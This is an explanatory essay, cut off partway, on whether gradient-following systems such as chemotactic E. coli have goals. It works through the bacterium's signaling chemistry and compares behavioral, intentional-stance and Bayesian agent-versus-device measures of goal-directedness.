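# When does gradient-following behavior count as having a goal?

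## How a bacterium climbs a chemical gradient without a destination

Chemotaxis is movement toward or away from a chemical. Many single cells do it, and biologists understand it best in *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium about two micrometers long that lives in the human gut. According to the University of Utah's *An overview of E. coli chemotaxis*, the cells swim toward amino acids, sugars and oxygen, and away from alcohols and fatty acids. In a test from the 1880s, an experimenter fills a thin glass tube with one of the favored chemicals and puts its open end into water full of bacteria. The chemical spreads out from the tube's mouth and forms a gradient, a change of concentration across space. After a while, many of the bacteria have moved up the gradient into the tube.

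Biologists have identified nearly every protein involved in *E. coli* chemotaxis, and no known part of the cell encodes the location of the source. Still, it is natural to describe the bacterium's movement as travel toward a target. The American Society for Microbiology's *Chemotaxis* (2026), an introduction for general readers, credits bacteria with both the ability to move and "knowing where to go." Since few facts about the mechanism are still missing, whether *E. coli* has the goal of reaching the source depends mostly on what "having a goal" means. Philosophers, biologists and AI researchers have defined it differently. They also disagree about trained neural networks, whose mechanisms are much harder to inspect.

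### Runs and tumbles

*E. coli* swims by rotating roughly six helical filaments called flagella. When the motors that drive them turn counterclockwise, the filaments form a bundle and push the cell along a gently curved path, called a run. When motors turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles, jerking around almost on the spot. Berg (1988), in *A Physicist Looks at Bacterial Chemotaxis*, put the average run at about 1 second and the average tumble at about 0.1 second, with a lot of random variation in both. After a tumble the cell runs again in a more or less random new direction, so in a uniform liquid it follows a random walk. One cell whose path Berg shows went through 26 runs and tumbles in about 30 seconds.

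An attractant is a chemical that makes the cell tumble less as its concentration rises, and a repellent makes it tumble more. In a gradient of attractant, the cell never steers, but runs that happen to go up the gradient last longer. Runs down the gradient keep roughly their usual length, which is why Berg calls *E. coli* an "optimist".

A small bias in run length is enough to move a bacterium up a gradient. A cell that can move only along a line, at 20 micrometers per second, might average 1.2 seconds on upward runs and 1 second on downward runs. One run each way, including a tumble after each, takes 2.4 seconds and leaves the cell 4 micrometers higher. This is a drift of about 1.7 micrometers per second, or about 8 percent of the swimming speed. Berg got the same figure by simulating 100 cells for 10 minutes each, with random turns and realistic timing. He remarks that the simulated tracks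 give the impression of a bloodhound following a scent, although the program contained only a rule for how long to run.

The same bias explains why cells gather at the source, where the concentration is highest. A cell that swims away in any direction enters a lower concentration, so its runs are of ordinary length and it soon tumbles. It makes a long run only if its new direction happens to take it back toward the source.

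### Why the comparison is over time

A cell could in principle find the way up a gradient by comparing the concentration at its front with the concentration at its back. This works badly for a fast swimmer, because swimming brings more molecules to the front than to the back, even in a uniform solution. Berg and Purcell, in *Physics of Chemoreception*, calculated the effect for a sphere that absorbs every molecule it touches. For a sphere of bacterial size and speed, their formula gives a rise in intake of about 4.5 percent at the front half and a similar fall at the rear. In a real gradient where the concentration climbs 10 percent over 100 micrometers, the difference between the two ends of a two-micrometer cell is about 0.2 percent. The false signal is far larger than the true one, and it points in whatever direction the cell is already moving.

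Small size alone can't explain why swimming bacteria don't compare concentrations across their own bodies, though it is the usual explanation. *Individual bacterial cells can use spatial sensing of chemical gradients* (Wheeler, Foster and Durham, 2024) showed that *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, which is also small, does make this comparison when it crawls over a surface. A crawling cell moves less than a fifth of its length in the minute or so it takes to respond, while a swimming bacterium covers tens of body lengths in its response time of about a second. The concentration around a swimming bacterium therefore changes far more from one moment to the next than it differs between front and back.

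The most telling evidence that *E. coli* compares concentrations over time is an experiment that Berg recounts doing with Brown. They put swimming cells in a uniform solution and used an enzyme to generate an attractant, glutamate, everywhere at once, so there was no gradient and no source. Runs got longer whichever way a cell was swimming. When the enzyme instead slowly destroyed the glutamate, the cells swam as usual.

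Experimenters have also measured how far back the comparison reaches. They attached a cell to glass by a single flagellum, so that the motor turned the whole body and they could see its direction. They then released a very short pulse of aspartate from a fine pipette. Counterclockwise rotation became more likely for about 1 second and then less likely than usual for about 3 seconds, and the two effects were equal in size. So for weak stimuli, the chance of a run depends on the average concentration over the last second minus the average over the 3 seconds before that. A constant concentration cancels out, and concentrations from more than about 4 seconds earlier have no effect.

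This window is a compromise. Molecules arrive at the receptors at random, so a longer average would be more accurate. But collisions with water molecules can turn the cell by as much as 90 degrees within 10 seconds, and tumbles turn it sooner, so a much longer average would mostly reflect measurements made while the cell was swimming in other directions.

### From receptor to motor

*Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* (Krembel, Colin and Sourjik, 2015) describes the short chain of proteins that links the water outside the cell to its motors. Receptors in the cell membrane bind attractant on the outside and control a protein called CheA on the inside. CheA is a kinase, an enzyme that transfers phosphate groups, and it passes them to a small protein called CheY. CheY with a phosphate attached moves to the motors and makes clockwise rotation, and so a tumble,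 more likely. When attractant binds, CheA becomes less active, less CheY carries phosphate, and the run lasts longer. The activity of CheA, or kinase activity, is the internal signal that sets how often the cell tumbles. It can be expressed as a value *a* between 0 (all off) and 1 (all on).

If this were the whole mechanism, the cell would respond to the amount of attractant and not to its change. It would make long runs wherever attractant was plentiful, in every direction, and get nowhere in particular. (A bacterium can make some use of the absolute amount. Godány, Khatri and Goldstein (2017), in *Optimal chemotactic responses in stochastic environments*, modeled an "inverted" strategy in which the cell tumbles more where attractant is plentiful and so tends to stay there.)

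*E. coli* makes this comparison through a second, slower process. The enzyme CheR attaches methyl groups, small chemical tags, to four or five sites on each of the main receptors, and another enzyme, CheB, removes them. Methyl groups counteract the attractant by pushing the receptor back toward the state that activates CheA. CheR works mainly on inactive receptors and CheB on active ones, so after attractant quickly turns receptors off, methylation slowly turns them back on. This takes seconds for a weak stimulus and minutes for a strong one.

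Krembel and colleagues describe how the methylation level in a swimming cell follows the attractant level with a delay of a few seconds. Binding depends on the current concentration, methylation on the concentration a few seconds ago, and kinase activity on the mismatch between them. Biologists call the methylation level a memory, which is fair, though it holds only an average number of tags that new concentrations keep overwriting. In Berg's account, mutants that lack both CheR and CheB, and so cannot update this memory, show the first, positive part of the response to a pulse of attractant but not the later negative part.

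### Why kinase activity returns to the same level

After a lasting change in concentration, kinase activity returns to its usual level, a process called sensory adaptation. The motor responds only within a narrow range of the CheY signal (*Imprecision of Adaptation in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis*). Without adaptation, the signal in a cell in rich surroundings would stay outside that range, and further changes in concentration would not affect the cell's tumbling.

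The return could have been a coincidence of well-matched numbers, and early models treated it that way. Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, found a simpler explanation. Let *L* be the concentration of attractant and *m* the average number of methyl groups per receptor. Kinase activity responds almost at once to both: it falls when *L* rises and rises when *m* rises. Now suppose that the speed at which methylation changes depends on kinase activity and on nothing else:

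dm/dt = F(a)

Let F be positive when *a* is low, negative when *a* is high, and steadily decreasing in between. If the concentration jumps to a new value and stays there, *m* keeps changing until F(a) is zero, which happens at only one level of activity, a\*. Since *L* doesn't appear in the equation F(a\*) = 0, a\* is the same at every concentration, though the number of methyl groups needed to return to it differs. *Design and Diversity in Bacterial Chemotaxis* explains that methylation slows and demethylation speeds up as activity rises, so the two rates can be equal at only one level of activity.

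The simplest rule of this kind appears in Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Tethered particle motion of the adaptation enzyme CheR in bacterial chemotaxis*. If CheR acts only on inactive receptors and CheB only on active ones, then

dm/dt = kR(1 − a) − kB·a

where kR and kB are the rates of the two enzymes. Setting this to zero gives a\* = kR/(kR + kB). The rule can also be written as dm/dt = (kR + kB)(a\* − a). In this form one can see that methylation adds up, over time, the gap between the actual kinase activity and its usual level. Engineers call this integral feedback control, and Yi, Huang and colleagues, in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, identified it as the principle at work in the bacterium. Many industrial controllers use the same principle to hold a temperature or a speed at a chosen value.

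An engineer enters the value that an industrial controller is to hold, but no molecule in *E. coli* stores a\*. It is the activity at which the two enzymes balance, and it shifts if the cell makes more of one of them. Barkai and Leibler predicted that activity would return precisely to a level that is not itself fixed. When they changed all the constants in their model at random by a factor of two, over 80 percent of the altered systems still came within 15 percent of a perfect return. Alon, Surette and colleagues (1999), in *Robustness in bacterial chemotaxis*, then varied protein concentrations experimentally. The steady-state behavior and the recovery time changed a great deal, but the precision of the return did not.

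### One cell through a rise and a fall

Yue and colleagues also give a formula for kinase activity, with measured constants, so it is possible to follow a cell with actual numbers. The attractant is MeAsp, a relative of aspartate that the cell senses but can't use as food. With *L* in millimolar (mM), the formula for normal cells is

a = 1 / (1 + exp[5.9 × (g(L) − 1.875(m − 1))]), where g(L) = ln[(1 + L/0.0182) / (1 + L/3)]

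The factor 5.9 arises because receptors work in groups, which amplifies small changes. Setting kR equal to kB keeps the arithmetic simple and makes a\* 0.5. The concentration around the cell starts at 0.100 mM, rises by 10 percent, stays there long enough for the cell to adapt, and then falls back.

| Moment | MeAsp (mM) | Methyl groups per receptor | Kinase activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| At rest | 0.100 | 1.98 | 0.50 |
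| Just after the rise | 0.110 | 1.98 | 0.39 |
| After sensory adaptation | 0.110 | 2.02 | 0.50 |
| Just after the fall | 0.100 | 2.02 | 0.61 |
| After sensory adaptation | 0.100 | 1.98 | 0.50 |

The rise in concentration lowers kinase activity to 0.39, and the cell tumbles less. Adding an average of 0.04 methyl groups per receptor restores the activity. When the concentration falls, those extra groups are still there, so the activity overshoots to 0.61 until CheB has removed them. The activity at 0.100 mM can therefore be 0.50 or 0.61, depending on the previous concentration.

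The starting level also hardly matters over a wide range, because the cell responds to the percentage change in attractant. A cell at rest in 1.0 mM, ten times the earlier concentration, carries about 2.99 methyl groups per receptor, and a 10 percent rise lowers its kinase activity from 0.50 to 0.40. A sudden doubling from 0.100 mM would lower the activity to 0.03, but Berg notes that swimming cells in the wild never meet such large, abrupt changes, because diffusion smooths them out.

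The concentration around a cell climbing a gradient changes continuously rather than in a single step. Jiang, Ouyang and Tu (2010), in *Quantitative Modeling of Escherichia coli Chemotactic Motion*, simulated cells in a gradient where the concentration grows by a constant percentage per unit of distance. As the cells drifted up, methylation kept rising but lagged behind the concentration, and average kinase activity settled somewhat below a\*. The algebra above shows that for methylation to rise at a steady pace, *a* has to stay below a\* by a constant amount, which is proportional to the percentage rate at which the concentration rises. This may also explain Berg's "optimism". Overall activity is lower during a climb, so in some gradients even the downward runs are about as long as runs in a uniform liquid.

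The climb in these simulations slowed only when the receptors approached their maximum methylation. With no sites left to methylate, the cells could no longer compensate for more attractant. This would happen at the same concentration whether the source was near or far.

Real cells don't follow the equation exactly. Clausznitzer, Oleksiuk and colleagues (2010), in *Chemotactic response and adaptation dynamics in Escherichia coli*, used fluorescent labels to track kinase activity in living cells. After large additions of attractant, the activity stayed below its earlier level. Recovery was also slower after a rise in attractant than after a fall. They could fit these speeds by making demethylation depend on the cube of the activity, dm/dt = gR(1 − a) − gB·a³, where gR and gB are again the rates of the two enzymes. With a\* at 0.5, receptors lose methyl groups at full activity four times as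 fast as they gain them at zero activity.

Yue and colleagues found a clearer failure in a mutant with only one type of receptor, in which methylation offset only about 92 percent of the attractant's effect. In such cases F depends on *m* as well as on *a*, and the steady activity varies slightly with the absolute concentration. This variation falls far short of showing that the cell is trying to reach a particular concentration.

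### What the cell holds and what it lacks

In a swimming *E. coli*, receptor binding reflects the current concentration, and receptor methylation provides a rough record of the concentration a few seconds ago. The balance of two enzymes sets the cell's usual level of kinase activity, and a fixed signaling pathway makes runs longer when that activity is lower.

As far as anyone has found, nothing in the bacterium represents the position of the source. In the glutamate experiment, the cells lengthened their runs exactly as they do on a climb, even though there was no source to find. The cell doesn't have a target concentration either. Its feedback restores only a level of kinase activity, and the cell returns to that level in poor surroundings just as it does in rich ones, without having to move elsewhere.

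The bacterium's signaling pathway also doesn't predict where a run will lead or whether a tumble will help, and the direction after a tumble is close to random. The only known way the motor affects the receptors is by moving the cell, which changes the concentration they detect.

Control engineers say that a circuit like this has an "internal model" of an input that steps to a new value and stays there. They mean that *m* can settle at any constant value within its range, so it can cancel any constant input. The model doesn't include where the attractant is or how swimming changes the concentration.

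### Four definitions of having a goal

A policy is the rule, possibly a random one, that maps what a system senses to what it does. The policy of *E. coli* maps the concentrations of the last few seconds to a probability of tumbling. A policy change is a change to the rule itself. Methylation changes how the bacterium responds to a given concentration, but it isn't a policy change because the rule already includes that adjustment. The creation process is whatever shaped the policy, such as natural selection for a bacterium, design for a thermostat, or training for a neural network.

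A utility function states a supposed goal precisely by assigning a number to each outcome. For *E. coli*, that number could be the concentration of attractant around the cell after ten minutes, with higher values being better. Anyone can write such a function for any system, even one that does not contain or compute it. An explicit goal representation requires more, because the system must have an internal state that stands for the outcome pursued and must use that state to select its actions. A ship's autopilot, for example, uses the stored coordinates of the port in this way.

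On the behavioral view, a system has a goal if it reaches the same end state from many starting points and despite disturbances. On the intentional-stance view, it has a goal if treating it as an agent pursuing that goal is the best way to predict what it does. On the counterfactual view, it has a goal only if its policy would have been different had its actions affected the outcome differently. On the representational view, it has a goal only if something inside it explicitly represents the outcome and guides its choice of actions.

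## The behavioral view: a goal is an end state reached despite disturbance

On the behavioral view, a system has a goal if it reaches the same end state despite disturbances, regardless of how it works inside. Suppose a torpedo veers toward a noisy pod of whales, then swings back to the ship it was chasing, and would have found the ship from the south as well as from the west. On this view, reaching the ship is the torpedo's goal.

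There is a good case for defining goals by behavior, which can be measured. People recognized goals in each other and in animals by watching them, long before anyone knew about neurons. Mechanisms also vary a lot between systems that reach the same end state. A crawling *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* compares concentrations across its body and a swimming *E. coli* compares them over time, and it would be strange if that difference alone meant that only one of them had a goal. Detailed knowledge of a mechanism hasn't settled the question so far, either. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), a podcast interview, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth said that the existing models of *E. coli* are simple dynamical systems with an occasional feedback loop, and that nobody has a way to extract goals or a world model from them.

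### Negative feedback

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) proposed to study organisms and machines only through their inputs and outputs. They called behavior purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a final condition, in which the system stands in a definite relation, in time or space, to another object or event. They conceded that this was vague, so they also defined a narrower class, behavior controlled by negative feedback. In this class, the system makes corrections in response to the error, which is the gap between its present state and the final one, and these corrections reduce the error. A homing torpedo works this way. A clock doesn't, because its hands aren't moving toward any final position, and neither does a frog snapping at a fly, because the strike is over before a signal from the fly could alter it.

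This definition also avoids an old worry about goals. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* quotes the philosopher Ernest Nagel as saying that many scientists rejected the notion because they took it to mean that future events help to bring themselves about. In a feedback loop, a present error causes the behavior.

Rosenblueth and colleagues mention one single-celled organism, the amoeba, which follows a source but doesn't predict where it will move. They would presumably have put *E. coli* in the same class. But chemotaxis involves two loops, and the definition fits them differently.

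One loop is inside the cell and regulates kinase activity. The gap between that activity and its usual level drives methylation, so it is an error in exactly the 1943 sense. The other loop runs through the water. Swimming changes the concentration the cell detects, which changes how often it tumbles. Nothing in this loop corresponds to an error. The cell responds to the percentage rise in attractant, which can be the same at very different distances from the source. It also keeps running and tumbling after it reaches the source.

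Rosenblueth and colleagues required a goal to be a relation to something outside the system. Feedback in *E. coli* holds kinase activity at a set level, but that level isn't a relation to anything outside the cell. Being near the source is such a relation, but the cell has no set point for its position. The bacterium qualifies only under their looser remark that a system needs some signals from the goal to direct it, since attractant molecules come from the source.

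Even the looser version has trouble when there is no source. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, recount a 1959 objection by the philosopher Israel Scheffler that people have searched for the Holy Grail, which doesn't exist and so can't send signals. The glutamate experiment raises the same problem. It had no source, so by the feedback definition the cells had no goal, even though each behaved as it does when climbing a gradient.

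### Measuring persistence and plasticity

Lee and McShea put aside the search for a definition and measured two kinds of behavior that philosophers had long associated with goals. Persistence is the tendency to return to course after a disturbance. They calculate it as

P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

where N is the number of moves, G is the number that bring the system closer to the goal, and R is the share of such moves expected by chance. On a line with no walls R is 0.5, and the formula becomes P = 2G/N − 1. A random walker scores about 0 and a system that never moves away from the goal scores 1.

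Plasticity is the ability to reach the goal from different starting points. Lee and McShea measure it as Q = 1/S, where S is the slope of the best-fitting line through a plot of median path length against starting distance from the goal. A system that always goes straight to the goal has a slope of 1, so Q is also 1. Detours make Q smaller.

They applied both formulas to recordings of *E. coli* in a narrow channel, with the attractant MeAsp at one end and none at the other. They noted each cell's position along the gradient every half second and divided the channel into bands. In one band, 13,748 of 26,303 moves went up the gradient, which gives a persistence of 0.045. Most bands came out near 0.04, so the cells were moving up about 52 percent of the time and down about 48 percent. (In the earlier example, the cell with upward runs of 1.2 seconds and downward runs of 1 second would score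 about 0.09.)

These figures describe a population. Most bands pool around 25,000 moves from many cells, and Lee and McShea assume that all the cells respond in about the same way. An average of 0.04 could also arise if one cell in ten climbed strongly and the others swam at random. A short track of one cell would not reveal such a small bias. Even if moves were independent, an observer would have to follow one cell for about 2,500 moves, or 20 minutes, before a persistence of 0.04 was two standard errors above zero. Successive moves within a run are far from independent, so the track would have to be even longer.

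The evidence about individual cells comes mostly from the experiments on bacteria attached to glass. These experiments show that a single cell's motor responds in the right way, but they can't show the cell reaching an end state, because an attached cell can't travel.

To measure plasticity, Lee and McShea drew an arbitrary goal line across the channel, at 300 on a scale from 0 (most attractant) to 1,022. The slope was 1.40, so Q was 0.71. With the line at 100, the slope was 1.99 and Q was 0.50. These scores are surprisingly high for cells that spend nearly half their time going the wrong way, and they probably overstate the bacterium's plasticity. Lee and McShea used only the tracks that reached the line during the recording. This filter favors direct paths, because a cell that wanders seldom covers much distance in a short recording, though Lee and McShea saw no reason to expect it to bias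 the slope. It would favor direct paths even among cells swimming randomly. Running the same analysis on cells in a uniform liquid would show how much of the 0.71 is due to chemotaxis, but Lee and McShea report no such control.

They also tested a person, who slid one finger along a grid on a metal plate to find a hidden heat source. Over 40 runs, the person's persistence was mostly between 0.08 and 0.47, depending on distance from the source, and plasticity was 0.18. Lee and McShea warn against comparing species across such different set-ups, but they conclude that goal-directedness comes in degrees and has at least two partly independent components. The first conclusion seems safe, but the second rests partly on the bacterium's high plasticity, which may come from the filter.

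The user has to specify a goal before applying either formula, so neither can identify one. The line at 300, for example, had no special role in any cell's behavior. Lee and McShea accept this limitation, and they propose no score above which a system counts as goal-directed.

### Optimizing systems

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system without requiring a separate agent. It is a physical system, including its surroundings, that tends to move from a broad set of configurations, the basin of attraction, into a much smaller target set, even if something disturbs it on the way. For example, if someone removes a wall from a building site overnight, the workers put it back, so the site and its workers together are an optimizing system. A satellite is not an optimizing system, because after a push it stays in its new orbit.

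For *E. coli*, the system is the cell, the water and the source of attractant. The basin is every position from which the cell can detect the gradient, and the target is the region around the source. If a cell is moved some way off, it will probably drift back. It never settles near the source but keeps wandering off and returning, so the share of time it spends there becomes steady, as does the density of cells in a population. The gradient also disappears as the attractant spreads out. Flint allows for such cases by suggesting a time limit or an outside supply of power.

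By Flint's definition, the bacterium controls its own kinase activity better than its position. The basin is a wide range of mismatches between attractant and methylation, the target is one level of activity, and a single cell repeatedly returns to that level.

Flint also asks how easily a tiny physical change could give a system a new target. Overwriting a few memory registers can make a robot carry a vase somewhere else. *E. coli* has no stored location to overwrite, so an experimenter has to move the source to send the cell elsewhere.

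### Search efficiency

Chis-Ciure and Levin, in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, compare an organism with a blind search. Their measure is

K = log₁₀(τ_blind / τ_agent)

where τ_blind is the average cost of reaching the goal by a random walk and τ_agent is the organism's own average cost. A K of 0 means no better than chance, and each further point means ten times cheaper.

Their example is *Dictyostelium discoideum*, an amoeba that crawls toward a chemical called cyclic AMP. They estimate the random walk's time as L²/D, where L is the distance and D measures how fast an undirected cell spreads out. With L at 100 micrometers and D between 30 and 40 square micrometers per minute, the random walk takes 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. They put the amoeba's own time at about 100 seconds, which is 150 to 200 times faster and gives a K of 2.18 to 2.30. Using L²/(2D), an equally common formula, lowers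 K to between 1.88 and 2.00. The 100-second figure looks like a bigger problem, because it implies a speed of 60 micrometers per minute and these amoebas usually crawl at closer to 10. At that speed, K would be about 1.4 to 1.5 even with the original L²/D formula.

Chis-Ciure and Levin give no value for *E. coli*, but the numbers in the previous section give a rough one. A cell that swims at 20 micrometers per second and turns randomly about once a second has a D of roughly 130 square micrometers per second, and it climbs at about 1.7 micrometers per second. Over a millimeter, the random walk takes about 7,700 seconds and the climb about 590, so K is 1.1. K is 0.1 over a tenth of a millimeter and 2.1 over a centimeter.

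The bacterium is the same in all three cases, but K rises by one whenever the distance grows tenfold. This is because the time for a random walk grows with the square of the distance, while the time for a steady climb grows only in proportion to it. So K is not normalized for the difficulty of the task when the movement is up a steady gradient, although Chis-Ciure and Levin describe it as automatically normalized.

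### The marble, the bubble and the thermostat

A ball in a bowl also reaches the same end state from many starting points, and it returns there after a push. Lee and McShea call this the problem of "overbreadth", meaning that the definition includes things that hardly anyone would say have a goal.

The measures make the problem worse. A marble on the side of a bowl full of honey creeps to the bottom without overshooting. Every move brings it closer, and its path is as long as its starting distance along the bowl, so its persistence and plasticity are both 1, higher than the scores of the bacterium and the person. In an empty bowl, the marble rolls back and forth, moving away from the bottom almost as often as toward it, so its persistence is close to 0. Few people would say that adding honey gives the marble a goal. We could treat gravity as background and remove it through R, but then R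 is 1 and the formula divides by zero.

Search efficiency has the same weakness. Random jostling by air molecules would take over 100,000 years to move a marble ten centimeters across a frictionless tray. Gravity moves it down the side of a bowl in about a second, so K is about 12. Chis-Ciure and Levin could answer that the random walk must have the same options as the organism, and that a marble has no options. That answer is reasonable, but it requires deciding that something makes choices before measuring how good they are.

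A bubble in boiling water is a similar case. Above a critical size, the vapor pushes outward harder than surface tension and the surrounding water push in, so the bubble grows. It rises toward the surface from anywhere in the pot and takes another route if a cook stirs the water. One could say the bubble is trying to get as big as possible, based on much the same evidence used to say a bacterium is trying to reach sugar.

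A thermostat with a furnace and a cooler also passes the test, because it returns a house to the same temperature after someone opens a window. This case is less awkward for the behavioral view, since Lee and McShea readily include it and the thermostat has a set point, which *E. coli* lacks for its position.

### Which replies exclude the ball?

One reply is to accept these cases as weak ones. Flint counts a ball in a valley as an optimizing system that tolerates only a few kinds of disturbance. It no longer reaches the bottom if a barrier blocks its way or it is turned into a cube. *Defining optimization* similarly says that such systems do optimize but are not the interesting cases. *E. coli* ranks above the ball on this scale, because a cell that swims into an obstacle can tumble and leave in another direction. But ranking the ball low doesn't exclude it, and the order depends on the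 measure, since the marble in honey ranks highest on persistence.

A reviewer of Flint's essay argued that an agent must also be able to learn, so that it can succeed in surroundings it wasn't prepared for. Without this condition, the reviewer said, global warming would count as optimizing for heat. The condition excludes the ball, but whether it excludes *E. coli* depends on whether a memory of about four seconds counts as learning.

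An energy requirement gives a clearer answer. Rosenblueth and colleagues reserved purpose for active behavior, in which the system itself supplies the energy. The ball rolls down using energy it got from being higher up, and the bubble grows using heat from the stove, but the bacterium runs its motors on its own reserves. In the MeAsp experiment, the cells couldn't use MeAsp as food, so the gradient affected when they tumbled but supplied no energy for swimming, whereas the slope of a bowl both directs the ball and moves it.

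But energy is a poor guide to goals in other cases. A wind-up toy supplies its own energy but may not be heading anywhere. Rosenblueth and colleagues give a soaring bird as an example of passive behavior, so by that standard a vulture gliding down to a carcass would have no purpose. *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, an early account of this research, calls energy "immaterial" because information is what travels around a feedback loop. A contributor to Edge, a website of essays by scientists, tentatively proposed a stricter condition, that a system acting on its own behalf must be able to reproduce and to carry out a thermodynamic work cycle, as an engine does. This includes bacteria and excludes balls, bubbles and thermostats. It would also exclude any robot that can't reproduce, however well it pursued a target. Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different*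 (2026) likewise attributes goals only to living things, not to hurricanes, but notes that biologists have no agreed definition of agency.

Requiring the system to sense its surroundings seems the best reply. Nagel excluded the ball because it has no internal parts that respond to one another and correct its course. *E. coli* has such parts. This requirement still concerns outward behavior, because an experimenter can test for sensing from outside by changing the signal and leaving everything else alone. The glutamate experiment did this, and the cells swam as if they were climbing even though nothing pushed them. An experimenter can make a marble roll as if downhill only by applying a force to it. A bubble also responds directly to pressure and heat, so there is no signal to fake.

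The same trick works on a thermostat: a match held under its sensor turns off the furnace even when the house is cold. So a behavioral definition that requires sensing excludes the ball and the bubble but includes both the thermostat and the bacterium. Separating the thermostat from the bacterium requires another condition, such as that the system's policy would have been different if its actions had different effects.

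## The intentional-stance view: a goal is whatever best predicts the behavior

On the intentional-stance view, whether something has a goal depends on how well that goal predicts its behavior. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) point out in *Agents and Devices* that someone who thinks a falling stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it falls along a parabola. Newton's laws give the path directly, so the goal adds nothing to the prediction, and neither the stone nor a marble in a bowl has one. Thermostats and bacteria are harder cases, because a goal does predict some of what they do.

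### Dennett's three stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) introduced the intentional stance in *Intentional Systems*, which describes three ways an opponent could predict a chess computer's moves. From the physical stance, the opponent uses the laws of physics to work out what every circuit will do. From the design stance, the opponent follows the program and assumes the machine won't break down. The best chess computers of the time were already too complex for either method to be practical. From the intentional stance, the opponent assumes that the computer wants to win and knows the position, and then asks what the best move would be.

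Dennett considered the choice of stance a practical matter. The intentional stance is useful when a system is probably well designed for something and its design or physics is too complicated to use for prediction. We can expect living things to be well designed because of natural selection. An explorer on a distant planet could learn what its creatures need and can sense, and from that predict much of their behavior without dissecting any of them.

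In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) described how to predict an object's behavior by treating it as a rational agent. The observer works out what the object ought to believe, given its position and purpose, and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will do whatever serves those desires in light of those beliefs. The observer starts by assuming perfect rationality and assumes less when predictions fail. Dennett applied this to people, clams, thermostats and even lightning, which an electrician had described as wanting to find the best way to ground.

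The procedure predicts the behavior of *E. coli* fairly well. The cell needs amino acids and sugars, so it ought to want them. It has information only about the last few seconds, so it ought to believe it is approaching food when the concentration has risen and leaving food when it has fallen. A rational agent would keep going in the first case and turn in the second, and the cell tends to do the same. The procedure also covers the glutamate experiment, in which the concentration rose everywhere at once and the cells had no goal by the feedback definition. A rising concentration normally means that the cell is moving up a gradient, so a rational agent would have wrongly concluded that it was doing so and kept going, as the cells did.

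Treating *E. coli* as an agent that seeks food predicts the details of its movement less well. An agent that believed it was swimming away from food would turn at once, but *E. coli* keeps running for about a second. It also breaks off many runs that are going the right way. An observer can assume it is less rational, but has to use measured run lengths to decide how much less, and those lengths already predict the behavior without any mention of food. Biologists can also now predict the behavior from its mechanism by calculating kinase activity, whereas someone watching bacteria enter a glass tube in the 1880s had little to go on except what the bacteria seemed to want.

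### Goals against devices

Orseau and colleagues turned the choice between stances into a calculation. They compare goal descriptions with device descriptions, which map a system's inputs directly to its outputs and mention no goal. Bayes' rule, starting from even odds, then gives

P(agent | behavior) = G / (G + D)

where G is the probability that the goal descriptions together assigned to the system's outputs, and D is the probability that the device descriptions assigned to them. Each is a weighted average over many specific descriptions. If the outputs were ten times as probable under the goal descriptions, the probability of an agent is 10/11, or about 0.91.

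Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving through a small maze with four colored balloons. A device description gives the probability of each move, given the triangle's last move and whether a wall, an empty cell or a balloon is in front of it. A goal description names one balloon. For each goal, they worked out the best moves from every position and assumed that the agent makes one of them with some fixed probability and errs otherwise. They averaged over all values of that probability, so a triangle that made mistakes could still count as an agent.

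The table gives the negative natural logarithms of D and G for six paths. A lower value means a better prediction. If the two values for a path differ by 1, the kind of description with the lower value made that path about 2.7 times as probable as the other kind did.

| Path | Device | Agent | Favored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
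| To the blue balloon by a poor route | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Toward one balloon, then to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

The poor route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but it is stronger evidence of an agent than the straight path because it is longer. The random path was classified as a device with probability 0.92, although neither kind of description predicted it well. Giving each of the four moves equal probability would have scored 138.6, better than either description, but Bayes' rule could only divide the probability between those two.

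The results also depend on which goals are compared. The path that changed direction is classified as an agent's only if agents may switch goals. When the goal was a single balloon throughout, the agent score was 92.1 and the device description scored better. Orseau and colleagues remark that the wall-turning triangle looks less like an agent once one knows the simple rule behind it, although one might be tempted to say it wants to avoid walls. But their four goals were all balloons, so the experiment didn't test whether "avoid walls" predicts that path as well as the rule does.

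In principle, the comparison would include every computable description, halving a description's weight for each extra bit of length. A thermostat is then "on the knife edge" between device and agent, because "start heating if it's too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally short. The move-choosing network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go, counts as an agent. It only reacts to the position, but describing it as a device takes a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at go" is short.

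*E. coli* can also be described briefly as a device that tumbles less when the concentration is rising. A thermostat's device description predicts nearly the same behavior as its goal description, but the bacterium's two descriptions differ in what they predict. Someone who knows only that the cell is trying to climb the gradient can't predict how often it will tumble.

### Measuring a goal against chance

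*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) leaves out the device description and measures how much better than chance a supposed goal predicts a system's choices. This measure is called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG.

A utility function has to yield predictions before anyone can score it. Predicting the best choice every time would be too strict, since real agents make mistakes. So for each level of average utility that a policy could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it. This assumes nothing about the agent except how well it does. For a single decision, these policies have the form

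π_β(d | s) = exp(β · E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β · E[U | d′, s])

where *s* is what the system senses, *d* is a choice, and E[U | d, s] is the average utility that follows from that choice. The sum runs over all available choices *d′*. The number β sets how closely choices follow utility. At 0 they are random, at large positive values they are nearly always the best available, and at negative values they favor the worst. MEG uses whichever β predicts best:

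MEG = max over β of the average of [log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n)]

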